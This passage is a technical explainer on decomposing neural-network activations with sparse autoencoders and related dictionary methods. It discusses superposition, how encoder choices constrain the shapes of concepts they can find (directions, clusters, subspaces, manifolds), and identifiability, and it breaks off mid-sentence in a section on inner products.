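# Decomposing neural network activations without labels: directions, clusters, subspaces or manifolds

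## What it means to decompose activations with a dictionary

Dictionary-based decomposition is a family of methods for interpreting the internal states of a neural network. A network computes a long list of numbers at every layer for every word or image patch it processes. The methods rewrite each list as a combination of a few parts from a large learned set, called a dictionary. They learn the parts without labels, so nobody specifies in advance which concepts to look for. Researchers then examine each part, hoping it corresponds to something the network detects in its input, such as legal language, the colour red or the time of day. These methods are part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes in terms people can follow. Much of the work on them since 2023 has dealt with large language models.

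### Activations and their coordinates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a vector for each token, called an activation. The architecture fixes the vector's length. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the vector passed from layer to layer has 512 numbers. A concept here is any property of the input that the network represents in such vectors, whatever shape the representation has.

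The obvious way to look for concepts is to examine one coordinate at a time. Researchers call the coordinates neurons when a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Others respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the same classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. They also found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers long thought most neurons in language models were polysemantic, though some now dispute this.

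Outside the neurons there is even less reason to expect readable coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix M, and build the inverse of M into the weights that read those vectors, the model computes exactly what it did before, but each coordinate means something different. The same change is possible in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. It isn't possible for neurons, because the nonlinear function singles out their axes. This gives concepts some reason to line up with those axes, but doesn't force them to. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training determines the directions that represent concepts, which need not match the axes set by the architecture.

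### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore represent far more than d concepts, each with its own direction, if it tolerates some interference. This is called superposition, and the interference arises because a strongly active concept also registers faintly on the directions of others. Superposition is useful only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one input, so most of the possible interference never occurs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime in which the concepts active at once are far fewer than the neurons, the neurons are far fewer than the concepts, and the concepts are far fewer than the patterns in which they can occur together.

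Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network. They trained it to compress five features (their word for concepts) of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were usually present, the network put the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength produces a reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, on each neighbour. It produces a negative reading on the two farther features, which the ReLU removes.

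If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues found when they tried to eliminate superposition through training. Suppose a single neuron can only fire or stay silent, and there are four equally likely, mutually exclusive concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore favors a neuron that fires for two concepts, even though nothing is in superposition.

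Superposition, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each concept is one direction in activation space and that an activation is a sum of a few of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. They expect the hypothesis to hold mainly because linear maps make up most of a network's computation, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored concept in one step.

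The hypothesis has become popular without becoming much more precise. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Concepts represented as circles or spirals are evidence against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. Whether a model appears to represent something linearly can also depend on how the concept is described. In a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer,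 concept and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which differ in the representations they regard as the same.

### The dictionary and the sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of directions, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. Write x for an activation and collect the unknown directions as the columns of a matrix D. D is the dictionary and each column is an atom. Each activation gets its own code z, a list with one coefficient per atom. The coefficient is a latent (usage varies: some authors give that name to the atom). Sparse dictionary learning, in the form that Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give it, chooses D and all the codes together so as to minimise

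Σₓ ( ‖x − Dz‖² + λ R(z) ), with every latent zero or positive and no atom longer than 1.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises codes that use too much of the dictionary. R is typically the sum of the latents (the L1 penalty) or the number of nonzero latents (L0), and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The length of the atoms is limited because doubling every atom and halving every latent would otherwise halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

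The dictionary usually has many more atoms than x has coordinates, so infinitely many codes would rebuild the same activation. Sparsity is what selects among them. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an efficient method that always works, and classical algorithms approximate it by many small steps for each data point. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a single pass through a network with one hidden layer:

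z = g(Wᵀx + b), then x̂ = Dz + c.

A linear encoder W scores each atom against the activation, a nonlinearity g sets most of the scores to zero, and a linear decoder D adds up the atoms that remain. The offsets b and c are also learned. Bricken and colleagues preferred this cruder method because it could handle the 8 billion activations they trained on, and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover concepts from the activations that the language model's own simple layers could not.

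Commonly used SAEs differ mainly in the nonlinearity g. Suppose the encoder gives four atoms the scores 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 and −1.2. A ReLU returns 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0, and an L1 penalty during training pushes more of the scores below zero. TopK keeps the K largest scores and discards the rest, so with K = 1 only the 3.0 remains. JumpReLU gives each atom a learned threshold and leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds that threshold; with thresholds of 0.5 the result is 3.0, 0.9, 0 and 0. The L1 penalty shrinks latents that should be large, because it penalizes a latent's size as well as its presence. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) favour JumpReLU with an L0 penalty in *Gemma Scope*. JumpReLU and TopK both better separate whether an atom is active from how strongly it is active, but only JumpReLU lets the number of active atoms vary from token to token. The nonlinearity also shapes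 each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which it is active.

Dictionary learning is older than language models. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, minimised squared error plus a sparseness penalty on 16-by-16-pixel patches of nature photographs. Most of the 192 parts they obtained were small, oriented, edge-like patterns, similar to those that drive simple cells in the visual cortex. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on images followed, and Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the layers of a language model in 2021. In September 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders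 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models. In an automated test of how well a short description predicts when a part is active, their atoms scored higher on average than single coordinates, random directions and principal components, though the advantage faded in later layers. Weeks later Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons using dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found an atom for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing its latent steered the model's answers towards the bridge. The same year, Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million atoms in total. Opinion of SAEs has since cooled somewhat. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover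 Unknowns*, concede that simpler methods have beaten SAEs at detecting or steering concepts specified in advance, and see the strength of SAEs in finding concepts that nobody thought to ask about.

### One circle, four descriptions

An SAE breaks activations into single directions, which assumes something about the shape of concepts. The drawbacks of this assumption are easy to see with a continuous concept that returns to its starting point. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, in some plane of activation space. Each hour takes up 15°, so midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. are spaced 90° apart around the circle. This is an idealisation, and real models may well be messier.

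*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the early hope that each direction would represent a single concept and the size of its latent something like intensity or confidence. If the dictionary for the 24-hour clock has twelve atoms pointing at the even hours, and the code uses one at a time, the fit is perfect at two o'clock. At three, the nearest atoms are 15° away on either side, so the best latent is cos 15°, which leaves an error of length sin 15°, about 0.26 of the radius. With n evenly spaced atoms, the worst error is sin(180°/n), so reducing it to 0.1 of the radius takes 32 atoms.

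If the code may use two atoms at once, four atoms are enough, pointing along plus and minus x and plus and minus y. 3 a.m. is then 0.71 of the midnight atom plus 0.71 of the 6 a.m. atom, and every other time can be reconstructed exactly too. A linear encoder with a ReLU computes these latents exactly, since each is the positive part of a coordinate or its negative. But the atoms no longer stand for individual times. The midnight atom is active from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., so determining the hour requires both latents.

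The sparsity penalty favours using more than four atoms, even though four already reconstruct the circle perfectly. With four atoms, the L1 penalty is 1 at midnight and 1.41 at three in the morning. Adding an atom that points at three in the morning would reduce the penalty there to 1. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) uses the same reasoning to explain why a large SAE is likely to devote many atoms to a two-dimensional concept.

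A cluster is a region of activation space with a centroid, and in its simplest form it has no adjustable strength. Twelve centroids on the circle at the even hours leave a worst error of 2 sin 7.5°, or about 0.26, nearly the same as with twelve atoms. But using clusters means making a different claim about the network, that its clock has twelve states, none of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Clusters also don't add up as directions do. If an activation carries both one of twelve times and one of seven weekdays, a dictionary of directions can represent it with 19 atoms, two of them active at once, while simple clustering needs 84 centroids, one for each combination.

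A subspace is the flat space that several atoms span, and a block is a group of atoms that a method switches on or off together to represent it. One two-dimensional block reproduces the clock exactly with a single active unit, although that unit carries two numbers. Engels and colleagues generalise the superposition hypothesis in this way, treating an activation as a sum of a few low-dimensional pieces, each in its own nearly perpendicular subspace. However, a block can represent any point in its plane, including the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any time. The fitted block doesn't specify that the times form a ring, so somebody has to plot the coefficients to see it.

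A manifold is, loosely, a curved low-dimensional set of activations. The clock is a curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number, the angle, locates every point on it. Its span dimension is 2, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model an activation as a sum of points, each from one of a few active manifolds. If every manifold is a straight half-line, their model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They acknowledge that the word "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope. Calling the clock a manifold is the most specific of the four descriptions, since it rules out everything off the curve and implies that the points between three and four o'clock are also times.

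| Unit | Parts in the dictionary | Active at once | Worst error (share of radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 12 atoms | 1 | 0.26 |
| Direction | 32 atoms | 1 | 0.10 |
| Direction | 4 atoms | 2 | 0 |
| Cluster | 12 centroids | 1 | 0.26 |
| Subspace | 1 two-dimensional block | 1 | 0 |
| Manifold | 1 closed curve | 1 | 0 |

Reconstruction error cannot settle the choice of description, because even an inexact description becomes as accurate as anyone likes with enough atoms or centroids. Bhalla and colleagues make the general point that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must have preserved their geometry, but may not have organised it usefully. Bricken and colleagues had already asked whether networks are in some sense composed of such atoms or whether the atoms are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not settle the question, but they took the recurrence of similar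 atoms across different models as a sign of something real.

One possible answer is that the right description is the one the network computes with. Lee and colleagues stress that reading a concept off an activation with a linear map does not show that later layers use it. The difference between what can be read and what the model uses can be large for cyclic concepts. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, questions such as "what month is six months after August?", along with similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. The months form a circle at the token that names the month. But in the middle layers the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for plain numbers, and then converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question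 about months, the model gave the month that matched the sum about as reliably as it answers such questions unaided. Engels and colleagues had concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that models use the circles for these sums. Both groups may be partly right, since moving the starting month round its circle would change the answer however the model then adds.

The space between the data points is even harder to interpret. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth ring through the average activations of the seven weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. In Llama, moving an activation halfway along the arc from one day to the next changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a shift of the same size off the ring changed it by between one and two hours. The arc therefore does not seem to represent the hours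 between the days. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are a discrete set of seven, and a truly continuous concept might behave differently. But the ring and a set of seven centroids match the same averages exactly and differ only in what they imply about the gaps, so reconstructing those averages is not enough to show which description is right.

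## How an encoder decides which concepts a method can find

An SAE's decoder determines which activations it can reconstruct, and its encoder determines when each latent is active. People usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it, so the encoder strongly affects interpretation. Hindupur and colleagues argue that each common encoder allows only certain shapes for these sets of inputs. Choosing an SAE therefore means assuming, often without noticing, that concepts have the shapes its encoder allows.

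### From nonlinearity to assumption

The argument begins with the nonlinearity g. Hindupur and colleagues show that the usual choices of g are projections, or simple combinations of them. A projection takes the vector of scores v = Wᵀx + b and returns the closest point to it in some fixed set S:

Π(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖².

For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries, and TopK further limits S to vectors with at most K nonzero entries. JumpReLU with threshold θ is the sum of ReLU(v − θ) and a second term that equals θ wherever v exceeds θ and zero elsewhere. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.9 gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The on-off step in the second term is a projection onto the corners of a cube, after a shift of one half.

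Training an SAE is then a two-level optimisation. The outer level is ordinary dictionary learning, and the inner level sets the code to the point closest to Wᵀx + b in S, the architecture's constraint set. An SAE can only use codes that this projection produces, so each architecture solves its own restricted version of the dictionary learning problem. The restriction may worsen the result even on ideal data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that computing sparse codes in a single pass is difficult even when the dictionary is fixed and known, and argues that SAEs' near-linear encoders are too weak to learn the usual sparse-coding solutions.

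The inner level also determines the receptive fields. Latent k of a ReLU SAE is active when wₖ·x + bₖ is positive, so its receptive field is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU shifts this boundary but keeps it flat. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only where its score is among the K highest. The boundary where two latents have equal scores, wₘ·x = w_q·x, is flat and passes through the origin, so the region where a particular set of K latents scores highest is an unbounded pyramid with its tip at the origin. A latent's receptive field is the union of the pyramids for all the sets that include it. Doubling x doubles every score without changing the ranking, so only the direction of x affects which latents are selected.

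For a latent to be active for only one concept, its receptive field must contain that concept's activations and exclude all others. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence between receptive fields and concepts a duality, because one can infer from an encoder what structure it assumes in the data, or design an encoder for data whose structure is known. ReLU and JumpReLU assume that a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. TopK assumes that concepts occupy different ranges of angle. It also assumes that they all have the same dimension, because it allows the same number of active latents for every input.

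Real concepts may well violate these assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues cite "onion" representations in recurrent networks, where both the length and the direction of a vector carry information, and the circles in which language models arrange weekdays and months. They also contrast truth, which seems to be one-dimensional, with refusal, which seems to involve several dimensions.

A TopK encoder can separate inputs by angle or by distance, depending partly on whether each atom has its own bias. Hindupur and colleagues analyse a version without these biases, which separates inputs by angle. *SplInterp* (2025) includes them and finds that the regions form a power diagram, which divides space according to weighted squared distances from a set of centres. With K = 1 and a bias of −‖wᵢ‖²/2 for each atom, the encoder picks the nearest centroid, because wᵢ·x − ‖wᵢ‖²/2 is largest for the wᵢ closest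 to x.

### Experiments on clusters

To test the argument, Hindupur and colleagues trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and a new design called SpaDE, on clusters that stood in for concepts. The simplest dataset had six round Gaussian clusters in a plane, spaced 60° apart and alternately 1 and 3 from the origin. The three far centres form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 from the origin, so the near clusters lie inside it. A ReLU latent is active on a half-plane, and any half-plane that contains a point inside a triangle also contains at least one of its corners, so no ReLU latent can be active on a near cluster alone.

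They scored each latent by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of activating points that belong to the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster's points that activate the latent). ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a far cluster but at most about 0.5 on a near one. A latent that completely covers the near cluster and two others would score 0.5, since its precision is one third and its recall is 1. In this layout, a half-plane could cover the near cluster and only one other, which would score about 0.67, so training probably accounts for some of the shortfall. TopK scored moderately on both clusters, though its best latent captured the far one well, and SpaDE reached 1 on both.

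Reconstruction error barely reflected these differences. With many latents active, TopK reconstructed the data best, and the other three SAEs did about equally well. TopK had learned to use two latents as coordinate axes for the plane, which gives excellent reconstruction but doesn't help tell the clusters apart.

A further experiment tested the assumption of equal dimension with five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had the same total variance but dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so the six-dimensional cluster needed k = 8. Hindupur and colleagues tried only powers of two for k, and each dimension is two below a power of two, so the results don't show the exact threshold. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents for clusters of higher dimension and explained over 80% of the variance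 in nearly all of them across settings. For one choice of settings, the number of active latents in SpaDE almost equalled each cluster's dimension.

The remaining experiments used activations from trained networks. Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on strings from an artificial grammar with English-like word order, then fitted SAEs with 256 latents to its 128-dimensional activations. They treated the parts of speech as the concepts, which formed clusters of different dimensions. TopK needed a different k for each cluster to bring the error below 5% of the variance. The best SpaDE latents reached an F1 score of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. The comparison favoured the older SAEs, because Hindupur and colleagues chose the settings that gave those SAEs their best F1 scores, but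 for SpaDE reused settings that had worked on the synthetic clusters.

The other network was DINOv2, an image model, run on pictures from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE again had the latents most specific to each class, with an F1 score of 1 for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Some of its latents also responded to recognisable parts, such as fins, hands and snouts. But the SAEs had only 200 latents, while a DINOv2-base activation has 768 coordinates, so the test did not cover dictionaries larger than the activation space.

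It is also unclear whether flat boundaries were the real obstacle for ReLU here. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to d + 1 points in general position into any two groups, so ten class centres in 768 dimensions are almost certainly separable, although the individual patches scattered around them may not be. The two-dimensional experiment was unusually crowded, but superposition also creates crowding because there are more concepts than dimensions. And in any number of dimensions, a ReLU latent cannot isolate the weaker of two concepts that share a direction but differ in length.

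### SpaDE

SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, replaces the directions in the encoder with prototypes, which are points in activation space. It measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype and converts the distances into a code:

z = sparsemax(−λd), where dᵢ = ‖x − wᵢ‖².

Sparsemax is another projection, onto the vectors that have no negative entries and sum to 1. It subtracts a common threshold from all the scores, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the threshold so that the rest sum to 1. Suppose the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5. With λ = 1, the threshold is −0.9 and the code is 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With λ = 3, only the nearest prototype stays active, and its latent is 1. SpaDE learns λ during training. It also penalizes each latent, weighted by the squared distance to its prototype, which draws active prototypes towards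 the data.

This design addresses both problems. The number of active latents can vary with the input, as it can for ReLU, and a latent whose prototype is in the middle of a near cluster can activate on that cluster without activating on the far ones. The encoder is piecewise linear even though it uses squared distances, because every squared distance contains the same term ‖x‖², which cancels when sparsemax subtracts the threshold. The result is exactly a ReLU layer whose weights and biases depend on which latents are active.

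SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts. Hindupur and colleagues say that latents may still respond to several concepts where this assumption fails, and that too much sparsity produces latents for special cases. In the planar experiment, SpaDE split one of the six clusters in two. Its latents always sum to 1, so they cannot express a concept's strength directly. A concept that varies only in strength needs at least two prototypes, one towards each end of its range.

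SpaDE did much worse on a large language model. When Bhalla and colleagues trained it on Llama-3.1-8B, it explained about 62% of the variance, whereas most of their direction-based SAEs explained between 84 and 89%. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which uses SAEs on a model of Othello moves, introduces a version that keeps the prototypes but compares activations with them by cosine similarity, and so returns to separating concepts by angle.

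### Cones and convex hulls

The decoder also involves an assumption, because the values latents can take limit what it can reconstruct. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) defines the concept cone of a dictionary as the set of all sums of its atoms with nonnegative weights. If a vector is in the cone, so is twice that vector. SAEs with ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK produce reconstructions that lie in such a cone once the decoder's offset is subtracted. In SpaDE and related methods, the weights must also sum to 1, so the reconstructions lie in the convex hull of the atoms, a bounded region with atoms at its corners. For two atoms of length 1 at right angles, the cone is the quarter-plane between them, and the convex hull is the line segment joining their tips.

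Rocchi and colleagues show that several older methods solve the same problem under different constraints. Clustering allows one latent per activation and fixes its value at 1. Archetypal analysis requires every atom to be a mixture of actual activations.

In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues argue that the difference between a cone and a convex hull determines whether a method can separate the concepts in an activation that carries several. Suppose an activation is the sum of a time of day and a weekday, each a point on a circle of radius 1, and the two circles lie in perpendicular planes. A dictionary of directions can have some atoms in the time plane and others in the weekday plane, so adding up only the time atoms recovers the time, whatever the day. But a point near the data, such as the centroid of a cluster, represents a combination like 3 a.m. on Tuesday. The weekday's contribution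 has length 1, so every such point is at least 1 away from anything that encodes a time alone. Bhalla and colleagues prove a more general lemma, that every point in a dictionary of points near the data is at least as far from the first concept's manifold as the smallest contribution of the second concept, minus the tolerance within which the points fit the data.

Mixing the points doesn't help, because the midpoint between 3 a.m. on Tuesday and 9 a.m. on Friday lies inside both circles and encodes no time or day. Bhalla and colleagues therefore leave point-based methods out of their main analysis. They suggest that such methods might work if each concept had its own group of latents and each group summed to 1.

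Requiring reconstructions to lie in the convex hull of a set of points doesn't by itself prevent a method from separating concepts. The difficulty arises when those points must also resemble actual activations. Hindupur and colleagues prove that mixtures of points can express any data that standard sparse coding could have generated, provided one may rescale the data and add an atom at the origin. For example, let x = a·u + b·v, with a and b between 0 and 1. The points 0, 2u and 2v suffice, with weight a/2 on 2u, b/2 on 2v and the rest on 0, and this code represents the two concepts separately. This doesn't contradict the lemma, which concerns points close to the data, because 2u and 2v lie well outside it. SpaDE's penalty also discourages such a solution by drawing prototypes towards the data.

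### Reading several latents together

Hindupur and colleagues require each concept to have a single latent that represents it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, drop this requirement. They define a concept as a set of inputs and let several latents represent it jointly, through the inputs that activate all of them.

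One latent in a ReLU SAE can separate a concept from the rest of the data exactly when the concept's convex hull doesn't touch the convex hull of everything else. Several latents together can separate it under a weaker condition, that no other data lie inside the concept's convex hull or right up against it. The near clusters in the planar experiment meet this weaker condition in practice. No single half-plane isolates them, but the overlap of a few half-planes does. No combination of ReLU latents read in this way can isolate a ring without including a cluster at its centre, or pick out the members of a broad category that fall outside a narrower one if they are intermingled with the members that fall inside it.

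Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on eight clusters in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent in one SAE had an F1 of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. With TopK, three latents raised the score from 0.441 to 0.958. Combining latents also helped with a cluster that a single boundary could have isolated, where three ReLU latents at the same sparsity raised the score from 0.475 to 0.996. One latent did poorly there because the trained dictionary contained none with its boundary in the right place. Failing to find a concept with one latent is therefore weak evidence about the concept's shape. Zhang and colleagues used labels to rank the latents and reported the best of ten training runs, so these figures show what is possible rather than what a user would find without labels.

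The gains were smaller on real data. In activations from the image model DINOv3, combining five ReLU latents raised the F1 for tench from 0.446 to 0.768. In embeddings of sentences from Yelp reviews, combining three latents raised the score for one-star reviews from 0.541 to 0.590. For thirteen of fifteen image and text concepts, the best ReLU score came from more than one latent. But when Zhang and colleagues compared both architectures, a single TopK latent gave the best score for twelve of the fifteen. The competition between TopK latents already adds boundaries that a ReLU SAE has to create by combining several latents.

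Zhang and colleagues use a concept lattice to organise these many-to-many relations. For any set of inputs A, let f(A) be the latents active on all of A. For any set of latents M, let g(M) be the inputs on which all of M are active. Suppose one latent is active on tigers and lions, and another on tigers and cars. Both latents are polysemantic, but only tigers activate both, so g(f(tigers)) is just the tigers. In general, g(f(C)) is the smallest set of inputs containing concept C that the dictionary can describe. If it is larger than C, no set of latents is active together on exactly C. Each node of the lattice pairs a set of inputs A with a set of latents M such that f(A) = M and g(M) = A. One node is above another if its set of inputs contains the other's.

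An apparent hierarchy in the lattice may come from the encoder. In an experiment on overlapping clusters whose labels had no hierarchy, the description of an inner cluster covered 92 to 95% of its outward neighbours, while the description of an outer cluster covered 70 to 73% of its inward neighbours. Latents active on inner points tend to stay active farther out, which can make an outer cluster look like a special case of an inner one.

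The lattices for a language model matched human categories poorly. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B to find latents that represented the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of the resulting regions roughly coincided with the letter's tokens. The latent for *b* was also active on *getBean* and *listBox*, and the latents for other letters also tended to be active on tokens with the letter in second place. These latents seem to respond to a letter near the start of a token rather than to the first letter. This mismatch could come from the model, the SAE or the choice of human categories, and the shape of the encoder cannot explain all of it.

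### Whether a mismatch hides a concept

Experiments by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that latents become less specific when a concept lies outside the shapes their encoder allows. ReLU latents activated on the near clusters in the plane, but also on the neighbours of those clusters. These results don't support the stronger claim in the team's blog post, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, that a latent will never activate for such a concept.

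Bhalla and colleagues found something similar in a real model. They sampled points in the space around the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B and recorded which latent was most active at each one. The architectures they plotted had latents that responded most to particular days, but their encoders divided the space differently, with flat boundaries for an L1-penalised SAE and angular sectors for TopK. When they compared SAEs with one another, the atoms matched poorly, but the codes matched well once they restricted the comparison to activations from a single manifold. The SAEs had apparently preserved much the same geometry while dividing it among different latents. Bhalla and colleagues call this division tiling when each latent covers a local part of a manifold.

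Some mismatches destroy information. A TopK SAE whose k was smaller than a cluster's dimension left more than a fifth of the variance unexplained, and grouping latents afterwards can't recover that part from the code. In practice, poor reconstruction of a concept suggests that the SAE has lost part of it, while good reconstruction with no latent specific to the concept suggests that the SAE has spread it over several latents.

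A more general limit is that all the experiments by Hindupur and colleagues use mutually exclusive concepts. Every data point belongs to one cluster, one part of speech or one image class, so its position alone can identify the concept. Activations in a large language model seem to combine many concepts, and the main SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues had sparsity targets of 64 to 256 active latents per token. Adding other concepts moves an activation in many directions. Movement parallel to a flat boundary doesn't take the activation across it, but can take it far from a prototype. Flat boundaries may therefore be less of a handicap in real models than in these experiments, while separating concepts by distance may be more of a handicap. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and expect latents to occur together differently when concepts overlap.

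### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A well-known result suggests that a method with no assumptions about shape could not work. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to recover the independent factors behind a dataset, such as the shape and position of an object in an image. They proved that, for two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible transformations mix all the factors but leave their joint distribution unchanged.

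The simplest example is two independent standard normal variables. If you rotate them by 45°, the new variables are also independent and standard normal, but each combines both of the old ones. Anything generated from the old pair could equally have come from the new pair, so you can't tell which pair is the real one from unlabelled data, however much you have. The theorem also covers distributions without this rotational symmetry, such as uniform ones.

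Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Their theorem rules out success for arbitrary data, but they note that real data may have structure that a method can exploit if it has a suitable built-in assumption.

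For SAEs, that assumption is mainly sparsity. If only one of two concepts is ever present at a time, the activations lie along two lines. Axes rotated by 45° would need two active latents to describe each activation instead of one, so a preference for sparse codes can single out the original axes. Theorems give precise conditions for this kind of recovery. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), a position paper, cites a condition based on the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with k or fewer active latents. If the codes are also sufficiently varied, the data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its atoms. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result that also applies when there are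 more concepts than dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that an SAE can fully recover the true concepts in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every activation contains just one. This result also requires a condition on how the concepts interfere.

These guarantees apply to data that are sparse sums of directions, and they weaken when a concept takes up a plane. Any three atoms in one plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with five atoms in the plane of the clock has a spark of at most 3. The condition then guarantees a unique code only when a single atom is active. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet such conditions.

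Rocchi and colleagues note that, in practice, small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or initialisation can produce very different SAE dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors. As a partial check, they propose testing whether a few SAE atoms can combine to reproduce directions learned from labelled concepts. Hindupur and colleagues suggest using weaker supervision that needs no concept labels, such as correlations between successive tokens in a sentence or the similarity of a network's representations from one layer to the next.

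## Checking what shape concepts have before choosing a method

Choosing a method is easier if you know the shape of a few concepts in the network you want to study. Researchers usually start with a concept whose values they can list, such as the days of the week. They run the network on text in which little else varies, plot the activations, and then move an activation along the apparent shape to see whether the output changes accordingly. This takes a few hundred prompts, whereas Bhalla and colleagues needed 500 million tokens to train each of their SAEs. But several of these steps can themselves produce a shape, so each of those steps needs a control.

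### Choosing a scale and an inner product

Whether two directions are perpendicular, or a ring is round, depends on the inner product, the rule that gives vectors their lengths and angles. The coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning, because later weights can undo any invertible change to them, so the model's output doesn't determine which inner product to use. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to the model's last step, which scores each possible next token y by multiplying the final activation by that token's unembedding vector γ(y). The angles between unembedding vectors can change while the output probabilities stay the same, so a claim that two concepts are perpendicular is incomplete without a specified inner product.

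The simplest option is to keep the raw coordinates. Another is whitening, which rescales the data until the variance is the same in every direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a causal inner product, chosen so that concepts which can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and its gender, come out perpendicular. In practice it is

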